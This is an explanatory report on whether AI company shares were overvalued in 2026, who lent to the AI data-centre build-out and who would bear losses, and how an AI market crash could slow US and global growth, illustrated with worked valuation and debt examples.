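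A simple formula links a share's price to expectations. It assumes that a company's payouts to shareholders grow at a constant rate for ever:

price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth rate)

The return investors require on a share is the yield on safe bonds plus the equity risk premium. If they require 8% a year and expect payouts to grow by 5% a year, the price is 33 times next year's payout. If they lower their growth forecast to 4%, the price falls by 25%, to 25 times the payout. If growth stays at 5% but the required return rises to 8.5%, the price falls by 14%. If both happen, it falls by a third, even though the company's current profits have not changed.

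Share prices of slow-growing companies are less sensitive to changes in expected growth. With a required return of 8% and growth of 2%, losing one percentage point of growth lowers the price by only 14%. If the gap between required return and growth starts at 3 percentage points, it would have to widen to about 5.5 to produce the 45% fall in the Bank's severe scenario. That is a big change for a whole market, but growth forecasts for a new technology can easily be wrong by about 2.5 percentage points.

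The formula does not work for a company growing by 40% a year, since no company can outgrow the economy for ever. Analysts therefore forecast the years of fast growth one by one and apply the formula only to the slower period that follows. Much of an AI company's estimated value then comes from distant profits, so a delay in those profits can lower the estimate substantially. At a required return of 8%, £100 due in five years is worth £68 today. If it arrives two years late, it is worth £58 today, or 14% less.

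Bailey said in Zurich on 9 November that returns on AI might take longer to arrive than markets expected (Alencar, 2026, *Bailey warns AI may not ‘live up’ to market expectations*). *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that he used electricity as an example of a technology whose benefits were slow to come. If AI's returns are also slow, investors could have paid too much for AI shares even if they were right about its eventual profits.

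### Priced to win

Bailey told the BBC that every AI company was priced to win. This is a claim about the companies' combined value, so it could be true even if each price looked reasonable on its own.

Suppose five companies compete for a market that will be worth £500 billion to the winner and nothing to the rest. If their chances are equal, each is worth £100 billion today. Four of them will fail, but someone who buys all five at that price will get their money back. Now suppose that each company's shareholders believe it has a 60% chance of winning. They will value each company at £300 billion and pay £1,500 billion in total for a market worth £500 billion.

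Netscape's failure, which Bailey used as an illustration, is weak evidence of overpricing because some companies fail in every new industry, and sensible prices reflect that risk. To show that AI shares were overpriced as a group, one would have to add up the profits their share prices implied and compare the total with what customers were likely to spend.

Investors distinguished between some winners and losers in 2026. Early in the year, shares in software companies and some large technology companies fell because investors feared that AI would make their businesses obsolete, according to the ECB's May 2026 *Financial Stability Review*. The ECB also saw signs that investors were increasingly differentiating among companies exposed to AI. In July, shares in chipmakers and hyperscalers tended to move in opposite directions.

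Many AI companies are each other's customers and can succeed together. A chip designer gains when a hyperscaler builds more data centres, and an AI developer gains from the extra computing power. Bailey's argument applies better to direct rivals, such as two developers selling similar models. But the links between suppliers and customers create another danger. The Bank of England warned in July that one disappointment could lower expected earnings at many companies at once, because five hyperscalers' spending supports so much of the industry.

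Bailey complained about AI prices, but in the same interview he said AI had "great potential to strengthen growth", as Dina reported. He had already listed "stretched" AI pricing among the risks to markets at the end of August, according to Alencar (2026), in *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready for the rise (or fall)*.

### What company results showed

Strong profits are the best argument against a bubble. The ECB's May review found that most large American technology companies were still meeting or beating earnings expectations in the spring of 2026. The Bank of England also attributed part of the rise in share prices to good earnings news. The PHLX index of chip shares rose 97% from the start of 2026 to 25 June, but if expected profits had also doubled, chip shares would have been no more expensive relative to those profits than in January.

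Oninvest's *Fear of lost profits led to inflated valuations of bigtechs, ECB confident* reported an ECB spokesperson's earlier argument that AI companies were very different from those of the dot-com boom. The spokesperson said they were highly profitable, had little debt and did not rely on AI alone, whereas unprofitable start-ups had led the earlier boom. The ECB did not believe then that a bubble had formed, although it called valuations questionable. The point about debt has since become weaker, as AI-related companies were continuing to take on debt according to the November edition of the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026).

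Cash flow was less encouraging than profit. In the second quarter, for example, Alphabet made a record profit but invested more than the cash its operations generated. This is possible because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its expected life. If a company spends $48 billion on chips and expects them to last six years, it deducts $8 billion a year from its profits. If the chips last only three years, the true annual cost is $16 billion.

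Reported profits may therefore be too high, which would make price-to-earnings ratios too low. The Bank of England found mixed evidence on how long AI chips last. Shortages have kept older chips in demand, but rapid innovation could make them obsolete sooner. Free cash flow, the cash left after investment, does not depend on how long chips are assumed to last. It was falling for the five largest hyperscalers, and analysts expected it to fall further.

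Low free cash flow is not a bad sign if the investment pays off. Between December 2025 and July 2026, analysts raised their forecast of the hyperscalers' 2028 investment from under $600 billion to over $1 trillion. To pay off, $1 trillion of investment would have to bring in about $230 billion a year after running costs, assuming the average asset lasts six years and investors want a 10% return. Buildings last longer than chips, which would lower the figure, but each further year of spending at that level would add a similar amount to the required annual earnings.

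Circular financing, in which a technology company invests in a customer that then buys its products, also made sales figures hard to interpret. A chipmaker might put $10 billion into an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. If half of that is profit and investors value the chipmaker at 30 times its earnings, its market value could rise by $150 billion without any money from an outside customer. The developer may later earn the money back from real users, so the sale may still reflect real demand. But the ECB warned in November that such deals made underlying demand "hard to gauge".

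Share price reactions to July's results suggest that investors had already counted on a lot of good news. Strong profits at Samsung and Alphabet did not satisfy them, though Microsoft's forecast did. In November the Bank of England described "repeated swings" since July in what investors expected AI companies to earn. When expectations change that much, a price could look reasonable one month and excessive the next, even if the company's current profits stayed the same.

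### Could such high prices be rational?

Uncertainty about growth can make a share more valuable, as the constant-growth formula shows. At a required return of 8%, expected growth of 5% gives a price of 33 times next year's payout. If growth is instead equally likely to be 4% or 6%, the average is still 5%, but the share is worth 37.5 times the payout, the average of 25 times at 4% growth and 50 times at 6%. The value is higher because growth of 6% raises the price by more than growth of 4% lowers it.

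Andersson and colleagues use a version of this argument, from the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, to explain why Nvidia's share price rose twentyfold from 2022. Shareholders can lose no more than they invest, while the possible gains from a new technology are very large. A high price for such a bet may be fair even if the bet later fails.

In the same theory, prices can fall even when the technology succeeds. At first, few companies use it, and investors can protect themselves by owning other shares. Once the whole economy depends on it, a failure would hurt almost every company, so investors demand a higher return for the risk. If expected growth improved from 5% to 5.5% while the required return rose from 8% to 9%, the price would fall by 14%.

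The simpler, behavioural explanation is that overconfident investors push prices above what future profits can justify, and prices drop when their confidence fades. Andersson and colleagues think both explanations imply a correction, so they expect one whether or not the prices of 2026 were rational. They give no date, and they accept that prices could be much higher in the future even after a correction.

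The historical evidence is too weak to justify such a confident conclusion. The examples are railways, electricity, radio and the internet, which are all famous partly because their shares boomed and crashed. Technologies that spread without a crash are easier to forget, and leaving them out makes a crash look more certain. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong because it gives no date.

Data on investors' behaviour do not show whether AI shares were overpriced either. Baudino, Bosio and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of investor behaviour in highly valued equity markets*, studied weekly flows into euro area investment funds from January 2007 to May 2026. They found that American economic conditions, including the AI boom, were the main reason money had flowed into American shares in recent years. Funds that held American technology shares reacted more strongly than broader funds to changes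 in interest rates, economic news and investors' appetite for risk.

Both rational and overconfident investors would buy on good news, so the study cannot distinguish between them. It also could not establish whether high valuations or the technology industry's ups and downs caused the stronger reactions. The study does suggest that money could leave technology funds quickly, which would make a correction sharper, whatever its cause.

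### Other institutions' views

The FPC's concern about valuations was widely shared. Valuation models in the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025) put the prices of risky assets well above their fundamental value, the level that profits and other economic conditions would justify. The IMF also thought that markets were complacent. Share prices had recovered since April 2025 by more than expected earnings had improved, according to The Irish Times, so investors were paying more for each dollar of expected profit.

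A year later, in November 2026, the ECB wrote that valuations depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI-related companies. It also recognised that AI might deliver large productivity gains. It focused on how far hopes exceeded current results and what would happen if news on AI adoption disappointed investors.

The Federal Reserve seemed less worried in 2025. Jerome Powell, then its chair, told reporters at the end of October that the highly valued AI companies differed from those of the dot-com boom because they actually had earnings. That was true, but a profitable company can still be overpriced. Cisco, which made internet equipment, was profitable at the peak of the dot-com boom in 2000, and its shares then lost more than 80% of their value.

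### Can anyone recognise a bubble in advance?

Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, is sceptical about bubbles in general. He thinks the word is useful only if it means a price rise predictably followed by a large fall, and he found no reliable evidence that anyone could predict such falls.

In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You searched American industry returns from 1926 to 2014 for cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the wider market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases, and in 21 of them the shares then fell by 40% or more within two years.

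Fama was right about average returns, which were not unusually low after these booms. Gains in industries that kept rising made up for losses in those that crashed, so an investor who sold every time would have avoided many crashes but missed large gains. But a boom did make a crash much more likely, and crashes were easier to predict with more information, including how volatile the shares were, how steeply they had risen, and how many new shares companies had issued.

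By June 2026, chip shares had almost doubled since the start of the year, while the S&P 500 had gained about 10% since December. Chip shares had therefore come close to meeting the study's test in six months, though the test allows two years. At least two of the warning signs were also present. Chip shares had risen very steeply, and companies were selling a lot of new shares. Alphabet raised almost $85 billion that way in the second quarter, and SpaceX, which is partly an AI company, had just made the largest stock market debut in history, the Bank of England noted in July.

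The study's figure of 21 crashes in 40 cases can't be read as the probability of a crash in chip shares, because the PHLX index covers only 30 companies and 40 cases are too few for a precise estimate. But the study gives some support to a warning like the FPC's, which was about the risk of a sharp fall and did not require the committee to know the right price. In Zurich, Bailey similarly called a possible bubble a risk to financial stability but said that "bubble spotting is an imprecise science", EconoTimes reported. July's 29% fall in chip shares was not a crash by the study's definition, but the two-year period in which one could follow the June peak runs until the summer of 2028.

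## Who has lent to the AI build-out, and who would bear the losses?

Bond investors have lent the most, mainly to a few large technology companies with strong credit ratings. Insurers, private credit funds and banks have also lent to weaker borrowers, often through separate project companies. Those loans would probably default first if demand for AI computing fell short of expectations.

### Why debt makes a fall in prices more dangerous

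When a company's shares fall, its shareholders lose money but the company owes them nothing, whereas lenders expect fixed payments on fixed dates. Suppose investors build a $10 billion data centre entirely with their own money, and its value falls to $6 billion. They lose $4 billion, but the data centre can keep operating. If they had put in $2 billion and borrowed the other $8 billion, the same fall would wipe out their stake and leave an $8 billion loan backed by a $6 billion building. They might keep up the payments as long as the rent came in. If the rent stopped, or if the loan fell due and nobody would refinance it, the lenders could lose $2 billion.

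Lenders usually owe money too. Insurers owe it to policyholders, banks to depositors, and credit funds to the banks that lend to them. Heavy losses on AI debt could make lenders cut their lending to other companies, the same effect that the Bank of England feared from a fall in AI shares.

Lenders provided little money early in the AI boom because the largest technology companies paid for their data centres from their own cash flow. In 2025 their investment outgrew that cash flow. By December, the Bank of England had cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside investors, mostly as debt.

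At the start of 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, thought the risks to financial stability appeared moderate, although private credit was becoming more important (BIS (2026)). *Building AI on credit*, a BIS paper by Eren (2026), reported that by October a rising share of the investment depended on long-term debt and complicated arrangements outside companies' balance sheets.

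### The money behind one data centre

Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana, is an example of these arrangements. Meta will use the campus but owns only 20% of it. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, own the other 80%, according to International Banker's *Financing the AI Boom* (2026). The two sides agreed to split about $27 billion in development costs in the same proportions, or roughly $5.4 billion for Meta and $21.6 billion for the Blue Owl funds.

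The financing depends on a lease. When Meta announced the deal in October 2025, it said it would rent the whole campus for an initial four years, with options to extend. Four years of rent would not cover the cost of the campus, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to compensate the owners if the campus loses value. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation, it may have to pay them an amount based on what the campus is then worth, up to a cap.

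The lease and the guarantee help the owners to borrow. Blue Owl arranged to raise part of its share through a private placement, selling debt directly to PIMCO, a large bond investor, and other selected buyers. PIMCO mostly invests money for others, including pension schemes and insurers, so some of the risk passes to them.

Many other projects follow a similar pattern. A hyperscaler takes a minority stake in a project company and signs a long lease or promises to buy computing capacity, as Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) explains. The project company then borrows against those promises. Banks provide it with funding lines, which are agreements to lend when it needs cash. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls the hyperscaler's side of such a deal "shadow borrowing" because its promises resemble debt but are mostly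 off its balance sheet.

If the hyperscaler renting a data centre leaves, the owners take the first losses, then the junior lenders, then the senior bondholders. Suppose the owners of a $10 billion data centre put in $2 billion, took a junior loan of $1.5 billion and sold $6.5 billion of senior bonds. The hyperscaler leaves, the building sells for only $6 billion, and the hyperscaler's guarantee adds $1 billion, making $7 billion available for repayment. The senior bondholders get all their money back, the junior lenders recover $0.5 billion and lose $1 billion, and the owners lose everything. Without the guarantee, the junior lenders would get nothing and the senior bondholders would lose $0.5 billion.

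The Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of November 2026 identified the main holders of the riskier slices of data-centre debt, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They were high-yield bond funds (which buy the debt of companies with low credit ratings), life insurers, business development companies (American funds that lend mostly to smaller businesses) and other private debt funds.

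The losses would ultimately fall on the people behind these institutions, though in different ways. A saver whose pension depends on investment returns would bear a loss directly. A life insurer that had promised fixed payments would have to absorb the loss from its own capital, and its customers would lose money only if that capital ran out.

### How much AI companies have borrowed

Central banks published several totals in the autumn of 2026. The totals differ because they cover different borrowers, periods and types of obligation.

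| Amount | Counted by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Bank of England | AI-related debt issued worldwide in 2026, up to early September |
| Over $305 billion | Bank of England | Hyperscalers' AI-related bonds for the whole of 2026, partly a forecast |
| Over $680 billion | Federal Reserve | Debt tied to advanced computing, issued by October 2026 |
| Over $1.1 trillion | Federal Reserve | Public debt tied to advanced computing and not yet repaid in October 2026 |
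| Over $3 trillion | Federal Reserve | Future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees at seven technology companies, without their debt |
| Over $4 trillion | Bank of England | Debt and similar commitments at the hyperscalers |

The $450 billion that Dina reported covers only about eight months, but it exceeds the $305 billion because it includes many more borrowers. The smaller figure leaves out chipmakers and independent data-centre operators. With their bonds included, the AI industry was borrowing more than the UK government, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

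Alphabet, Amazon and Meta alone had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by August, according to Wealth Professional's *AI just sold more bonds in eight months*. The hyperscalers therefore probably issued between $220 billion and $305 billion of the $450 billion. This leaves roughly $145 billion to $230 billion for other companies, or about a third to a half of the total, if the Bank counted bonds in the same way each time.

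The Federal Reserve's $680 billion is harder to reconcile with the Bank's September figure. AI companies had borrowed about $56 billion a month up to early September. Two more months at that pace would bring the total to only about $560 billion, so either borrowing sped up sharply or the Federal Reserve used a wider definition. Its definition included public bond sales and bonds that companies can sell only to large institutions, but excluded many private placements, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The $599 billion in that headline is a separate estimate from late November, yet it is lower than the Federal Reserve's figure for October, which suggests that definitions explain much of the gap.

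The percentages are also easy to confuse because they measure different parts of the bond market. The Bank's November Financial Stability Report said hyperscalers accounted for about 8% of the investment-grade bonds (those with relatively high credit ratings) issued worldwide that year. The Federal Reserve put the share for advanced computing at about 31%, up from less than 6% in 2023, but it counted a wider group of borrowers and excluded banks and other financial companies from the comparison. In July the Bank reported that hyperscalers accounted for over 15% of new investment-grade bonds in US dollars up to early May.

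The totals in the last two rows of the table include commitments as well as debt. The Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and more than $2 trillion of residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which require customers to pay for computing capacity or equipment whether or not they use it. Lichtenberg lists the seven companies as Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The Bank's total covered Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. The July report's five hyperscalers did not include SpaceX, so comparisons between the two reports need care.

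Leases that had not yet started were growing quickly. At the end of 2025, the rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion of them at five hyperscalers, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). About six months later, the Federal Reserve's total was more than $1 trillion, but it covered seven companies, so only part of the increase was growth.

None of these totals is a forecast of losses. The companies will get computing capacity for most of the money, which they will pay over many years. The Federal Reserve did not discount the later payments, so a lease that costs $5 billion a year for 20 years adds $100 billion to its count, although those payments are worth about $62 billion today at an interest rate of 5%. The rows also should not be added together, because more than one may cover the same building. If a project company borrows $8 billion and a hyperscaler guarantees part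 of its value, the figures may include both the debt and the guarantee.

### Suppliers that fund their customers

Some of the purchase commitments behind AI debt come from companies that depend on their own suppliers for money. In a deal announced in November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the AI developer Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, which would supply it using Nvidia's chips.

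The suppliers' money could cover at most half of that bill. Anthropic had to get the rest from customers or other investors, so the deal was only partly circular. The suppliers also received shares in Anthropic, which could become worth much more than the chips and computing time they sold. A supplier might therefore reasonably accept the deal even if it did not want to inflate its sales.

A lender still has reason to worry. Suppose a bank finances a new data centre because an AI developer has signed a ten-year contract to use it, which the bank takes as evidence of demand. If the developer pays with money from its chip supplier, the bank is relying on the supplier's willingness to keep investing. Weak demand for AI would hurt both the developer's sales and the supplier's profits, so the developer could lose its income and the supplier's funding at the same time.

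Chipmakers and hyperscalers have made similar deals with neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, as The Next Web (2026) reported from the BIS's annual report in June. The same company can be a project's investor, customer and supplier, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). If that company got into trouble, the project could lose funding, income and equipment at once.

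### Why chips make poor collateral

Collateral is property that a lender can take and sell if the borrower fails to pay. Good collateral holds its value for longer than the loan lasts. Land usually does, but AI chips may not, because a newer chip can do the same work more cheaply and with less electricity.

Suppose a lender provides $7 billion towards $10 billion of chips, and the borrower repays $1 billion a year. After three years the borrower owes $4 billion. If the chips lose value evenly over six years, they are still worth $5 billion, which covers the debt. If they last only four years, they are worth $2.5 billion, and the lender would lose $1.5 billion if the borrower failed.

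The chips held as collateral could also lose value just when lenders need to sell them. Borrowers are most likely to fail when demand for AI computing is weak, and used chips would then be hard to sell. If many lenders seized and sold chips at once, prices would fall further.

Most AI debt has so far paid for data-centre buildings and their equipment, not for the chips inside them, according to the July Financial Stability Report. This reduces the risk that the assets will lose their value before the debt is repaid, but does not remove it. Much of the debt runs for more than ten years, and an advanced data centre can become outdated sooner if it cannot support the latest chips. Its rent and resale value would then fall while the owner still owed money.

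Chips will also need much more financing. JP Morgan, the American bank, estimated that companies might have to raise over $2 trillion for AI chips over five years. Loans could be short enough to be repaid within a chip's useful life, but the Bank of England noted that most credit investors prefer to lend for longer.

Chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips that borrowers use as collateral, and may also buy shares in the borrower, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's report. The guarantee protects the lender only as long as the chipmaker can pay. In a slump, a chipmaker might face many claims while selling fewer new chips, and the lender would be relying on the same industry for both the loan repayments and the guarantee.

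### What lenders can and cannot see

The clearest figure for banks is from the Federal Reserve, which found that the largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data-centre developers, project companies, private credit funds and electricity suppliers. This total includes both safe and risky loans. A bank is far more likely to lose money on a loan to a half-built data centre with one tenant than on a loan to Microsoft.

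The figure also weakens the idea that the risk has simply moved out of banks. In May, Shaping Tomorrow argued that losses would fall on insurers, pension funds and a pool of private credit several times larger than banks' visible exposure. But private credit funds borrow from banks, so heavy losses at the funds could cause losses at the banks. In November, the ECB thought that euro area banks had no material direct exposure to a correction in AI assets but could suffer through their strong ties to other financial companies.

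Private credit lenders were becoming more involved. The July Financial Stability Report cited an estimate by the OECD, a research organisation for mostly wealthy countries, that the share of private credit financing AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. These loans are harder to track than public bonds because the lender and borrower can negotiate the terms in private. The Federal Reserve said private deals made total AI debt harder to measure.

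Investors need to know the terms of the loans as well as their size to judge the risk. According to the July report, the riskiness of a project company's debt depends especially on the quality of the leases and guarantees behind it. A 15-year lease that the tenant cannot cancel gives lenders much better protection than a four-year lease with a capped guarantee, though both might support a loan of the same size.

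Guarantees are especially hard to judge because many could fall due together. Suppose a hyperscaler has guaranteed ten data centres, and each guarantee has a 5% chance of costing it $1 billion. If the risks were unrelated, it would almost never have to pay on five or more at once. But weak demand for AI computing would lower the value of all ten buildings, so several billion dollars of claims could easily follow a year with none.

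In November the Bank of England concluded that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that the hyperscalers' $4 trillion of debt and commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue. Its July report had already listed complicated debt structures as a concern but gave no total for the commitments. The new total did not show which lenders would lose money on which projects.

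Opacity can cause damage before any borrower defaults. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a speech on 16 November that opacity could make sell-offs worse, because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Investors who can't tell which funds hold bad data-centre loans may also withdraw money from funds that hold none.

### How strong are the borrowers?

The best reply to these worries is that the largest borrowers can afford their debts. Most hyperscalers have credit ratings of AA- or higher, near the top of the scale. PIMCO's analysts, quoted in International Banker, wrote in May that net leverage at four of the five was "barely positive", meaning their debts only slightly exceeded their cash. They also found that technology companies had less leverage than any other American industry. PIMCO invests in AI debt, including the Hyperion deal, but its leverage figures are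 consistent with the high credit ratings.

The Bank reported in July that the bond market had easily absorbed the hyperscalers' debt, even though some forecasters expected technology to overtake banks that year as the largest sector in the US dollar investment-grade market. If AI shares fell by half, a company like Microsoft could still pay its bondholders from the profits of its older businesses.

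Investment is taking up more of the five companies' cash, leaving them less to absorb a shock. In the spring, analysts expected them to invest nearly $690 billion in 2026, or 94% of their operating cash flow, up from 40% in 2023. If that cash flow came in 10% below forecast, it would fall about $30 billion short of their planned investment, before any dividends. They could borrow more or cut investment, but cuts would hurt suppliers and data-centre developers that have debts of their own.

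Measures of debt also leave out many of the commitments that support project companies. Barr expected the seven companies in the Federal Reserve's study to have more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by the end of 2026. Their other commitments were potentially almost four times as large, though the two amounts are not directly comparable.

Oracle has more debt relative to its earnings and a lower credit rating than the other four hyperscalers, so the argument from strong credit ratings does not cover it. The BIS found that the cost of insuring hyperscalers' debt against default had already risen by March, especially for lower-rated companies.

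Smaller borrowers, such as neoclouds and independent data-centre developers, are the least protected because they often lack a large, profitable older business to fall back on. AI companies issued 41% of new American high-yield bonds in the first half of 2026, excluding refinancing, yet made up only 1% of a leading high-yield index at the end of 2025. By November, lower-rated AI borrowers had to pay more relative to safer borrowers than before, according to EconoTimes.

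A project company with a strong tenant falls between these groups. Its lenders benefit from the hyperscaler's credit rating while the lease lasts, but the hyperscaler may decide not to renew even if it can pay. If the guarantee then fell short, lenders to the data centre could lose money while the hyperscaler's own bondholders received every payment on time.

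## How could an AI crash slow global growth?

After an AI crash, shareholders would spend less, technology companies would cancel data centres, chip exporters would lose orders and other companies would pay more to borrow. The best estimate is that the first two effects would reduce US growth by about half a percentage point in the first year, too little to cause a recession. The damage would be much greater if lenders also cut credit to companies unrelated to AI.

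In October 2026 the IMF forecast global growth of 3.1% for the year, down from 3.5% in 2025 (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). Strong AI investment was offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East (Lawder, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026). The IMF already assumed that the AI boom would moderate, so a gentle slowdown in AI investment would not by itself make the forecast wrong, but a crash probably would.

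### Households that own shares

People tend to spend more when their shares rise and less when they fall, even if they don't sell any. Economists call this the wealth effect and measure it in cents of annual spending per dollar of wealth. Bigot and Espic put it at about 2.7 cents for American shares, according to economist Menzie Chinn's Econbrowser blog post *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). The effect is small partly because rich households own most shares, and they can respond to a loss by saving less rather than spending less.

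If American households lost $10 trillion on their shares and cut their spending by 3 cents a year for each dollar lost, they would spend $300 billion less a year. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts $840 billion of data-centre spending at about 2.5% of American GDP, which implies annual output of about $34 trillion. The cut in spending would therefore equal 0.9% of GDP. At 2.7 cents per dollar, it would be $270 billion, or 0.8%.

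A loss of $10 trillion is about four and a half times what the chip companies in the PHLX index lost in July. Foreigners own some of the shares in American companies, so the companies' market value would have to fall by more than $10 trillion for American households to lose that much. If foreigners owned a fifth, a $10 trillion fall would cost American households $8 trillion, and they would spend $240 billion less. Foreigners would lose the other $2 trillion and spend less in their own countries.

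Consumption would grow more slowly even if share prices just stopped rising. Bigot and Espic attributed about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025 to gains in share wealth. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, consumption grew by 2.5%. If rising shares again supplied half of that growth, other sources added about $280 billion, given that consumption is roughly two-thirds of GDP. A $10 trillion loss of share wealth would reduce spending by almost as much, leaving consumption nearly flat for a year.

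That calculation assumes that households adjust within a year and that the Federal Reserve does nothing, so it probably overstates the first-year effect. Chinn considered a smaller loss of $3 trillion, which would cut spending by about $80 billion, or 0.2% of output. He concluded that American growth would stay positive if nothing else changed.

### Cancelled data centres

GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. This matters for data centres because most of their equipment is imported. Furman, an economist at Harvard, assumed that imports make up close to 90% of spending on computers, 80% of spending on communications equipment and only 10% of spending on construction, for an average of 75% across data-centre investment. On these assumptions, when a company cancels $100 million of data-centre investment, American GDP falls directly by only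 $25 million and foreign suppliers lose the other $75 million.

By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman estimates that the build-out had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, roughly a quarter of that amount. He used FRB/US, a Federal Reserve forecasting model that accounts for knock-on effects on jobs and spending, and for the Federal Reserve raising interest rates in response to extra demand. When he included the stock market boom, the estimated rise in GDP was about 0.6%, and unemployment was about 0.3 percentage points lower.

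Fortune (2025) reported a much larger figure from Furman's earlier work, which found that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Furman thought the economy would probably still have grown noticeably without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. He guessed that extra growth in other industries might have replaced about half of what AI added.

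At the ratings company S&P Global, Panday and Gruenwald estimated that data centres and related technology had raised GDP by about 0.5 percentage points in the second quarter of 2025. Their estimate is higher than Furman's even though the build-out was smaller then, probably in large part because they also counted software and research, which American companies mostly produce at home.

Furman estimates that the United States would lose 0.3% if data-centre spending fell back to its old trend. If all $840 billion of spending stopped, the direct loss would be about $210 billion, or 0.6% of GDP. A complete halt is unlikely because the technology companies have signed leases and purchase contracts they can't easily leave, and some data centres are already half built.

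A later crash could reduce GDP by more. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimated in *Financing the AI Buildout* that American data centres would require about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. That is a larger share of the economy than in the railway or telecommunications booms. If a quarter of that investment still went to American producers, an abrupt halt would cut GDP by about 0.9%. In Furman's model, the build-out alone would be adding 0.7% to GDP by the end of 2028 if it kept growing by another half a percent of GDP each year.

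Other kinds of investment might replace some of what was lost. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of American GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, partly because interest rates were high, and a crash would probably lower them. Prices might fall too, since Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that the boom had pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips, which makers of phones and cars also need. They also found that AI's effect on productivity was still small, so a crash in 2026 would have hurt the economy more through lost spending than through lost efficiency.

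### Lost orders for chip exporters

Extra data-centre spending came to 1.3% of GDP, of which about 1 percentage point went on imported equipment. These imports are worth roughly $340 billion a year to foreign suppliers, or about 0.3% of world output. If the spending ended, the lost exports would have little effect on most countries but would badly hurt a few economies in East Asia.

For example, an economy's exports of AI hardware might equal 15% of its GDP, with half their value produced at home and half coming from imported parts. If foreign orders fell by 40%, the economy would lose 3% of its GDP, before any effect on wages or local spending. It would also buy fewer parts from its neighbours, so their exports would fall too.

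The exporters would struggle to find other buyers. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment, Kurtenbach reported. Growth has also become more concentrated. In October the IMF calculated that 32 economies were producing 95% of global growth, down from 54 in April, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The strongest performers had close ties to the AI supply chain and little exposure to the energy shock, so a crash would hit some of the countries holding up the global average.

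There is a precedent from 2001, when American companies cut their spending on computers and telecommunications equipment. The United States had only a mild recession, but Taiwan and Singapore, which relied heavily on electronics exports, had worse ones.

A loss of 0.6% of American GDP is about 0.2% of world output, and the exporters' lost sales come to another 0.3%, so the world would lose roughly 0.5% of its output. This total is a little high because some imported equipment contains American components. It is still larger than the effect of the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which the IMF estimated was reducing global growth by 0.3 percentage points in 2026, after oil producers and importers had adapted.

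### Dearer finance for other companies

None of these figures includes a credit squeeze. After losing money on AI, investors would probably demand higher credit spreads from other companies. In the Bank of England's July crash scenario, spreads rise by 3.5 percentage points. A company that has never invested in AI but has to refinance £100 million of debt then pays £3.5 million more in interest a year. If it earns £10 million before interest and was paying £5 million in interest, its profit before tax falls from £5 million to £1.5 million. It might well postpone a new factory or stop hiring.

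The effect builds gradually, because companies with fixed-rate bonds pay the higher spread only when they borrow again. Companies with low credit ratings and loans about to fall due would suffer first. Spreads were in the lower half of their historical range in July, so they had plenty of room to rise.

A crash could also make borrowing cheaper for some companies. In its November Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England wrote that AI investment might be pushing up real interest rates (rates after inflation) around the world by increasing the demand for capital. If technology companies stopped borrowing, that pressure would ease. Large, safe companies might then pay less interest, even while risky ones struggled to borrow at all. In July the Bank had found little evidence that AI borrowers were crowding out other companies, which suggests the relief would be modest.

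### What crash scenarios assume

The published scenarios differ mainly in how large a shock they assume and whether they include credit.

| Scenario | Assumed shock | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Econbrowser, November 2026 | American share wealth falls by $3 trillion and does not recover that quarter | American growth slows but stays positive |
| Furman, November 2026 | The data-centre boom ends and the gains in AI shares disappear | American growth is about 0.5 percentage points lower in the first year and 0.25 points lower in the second |
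| Bank of England, July 2026 | American shares fall 45% over six quarters, credit spreads rise by 3.5 percentage points and the dollar stays weaker | British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points |

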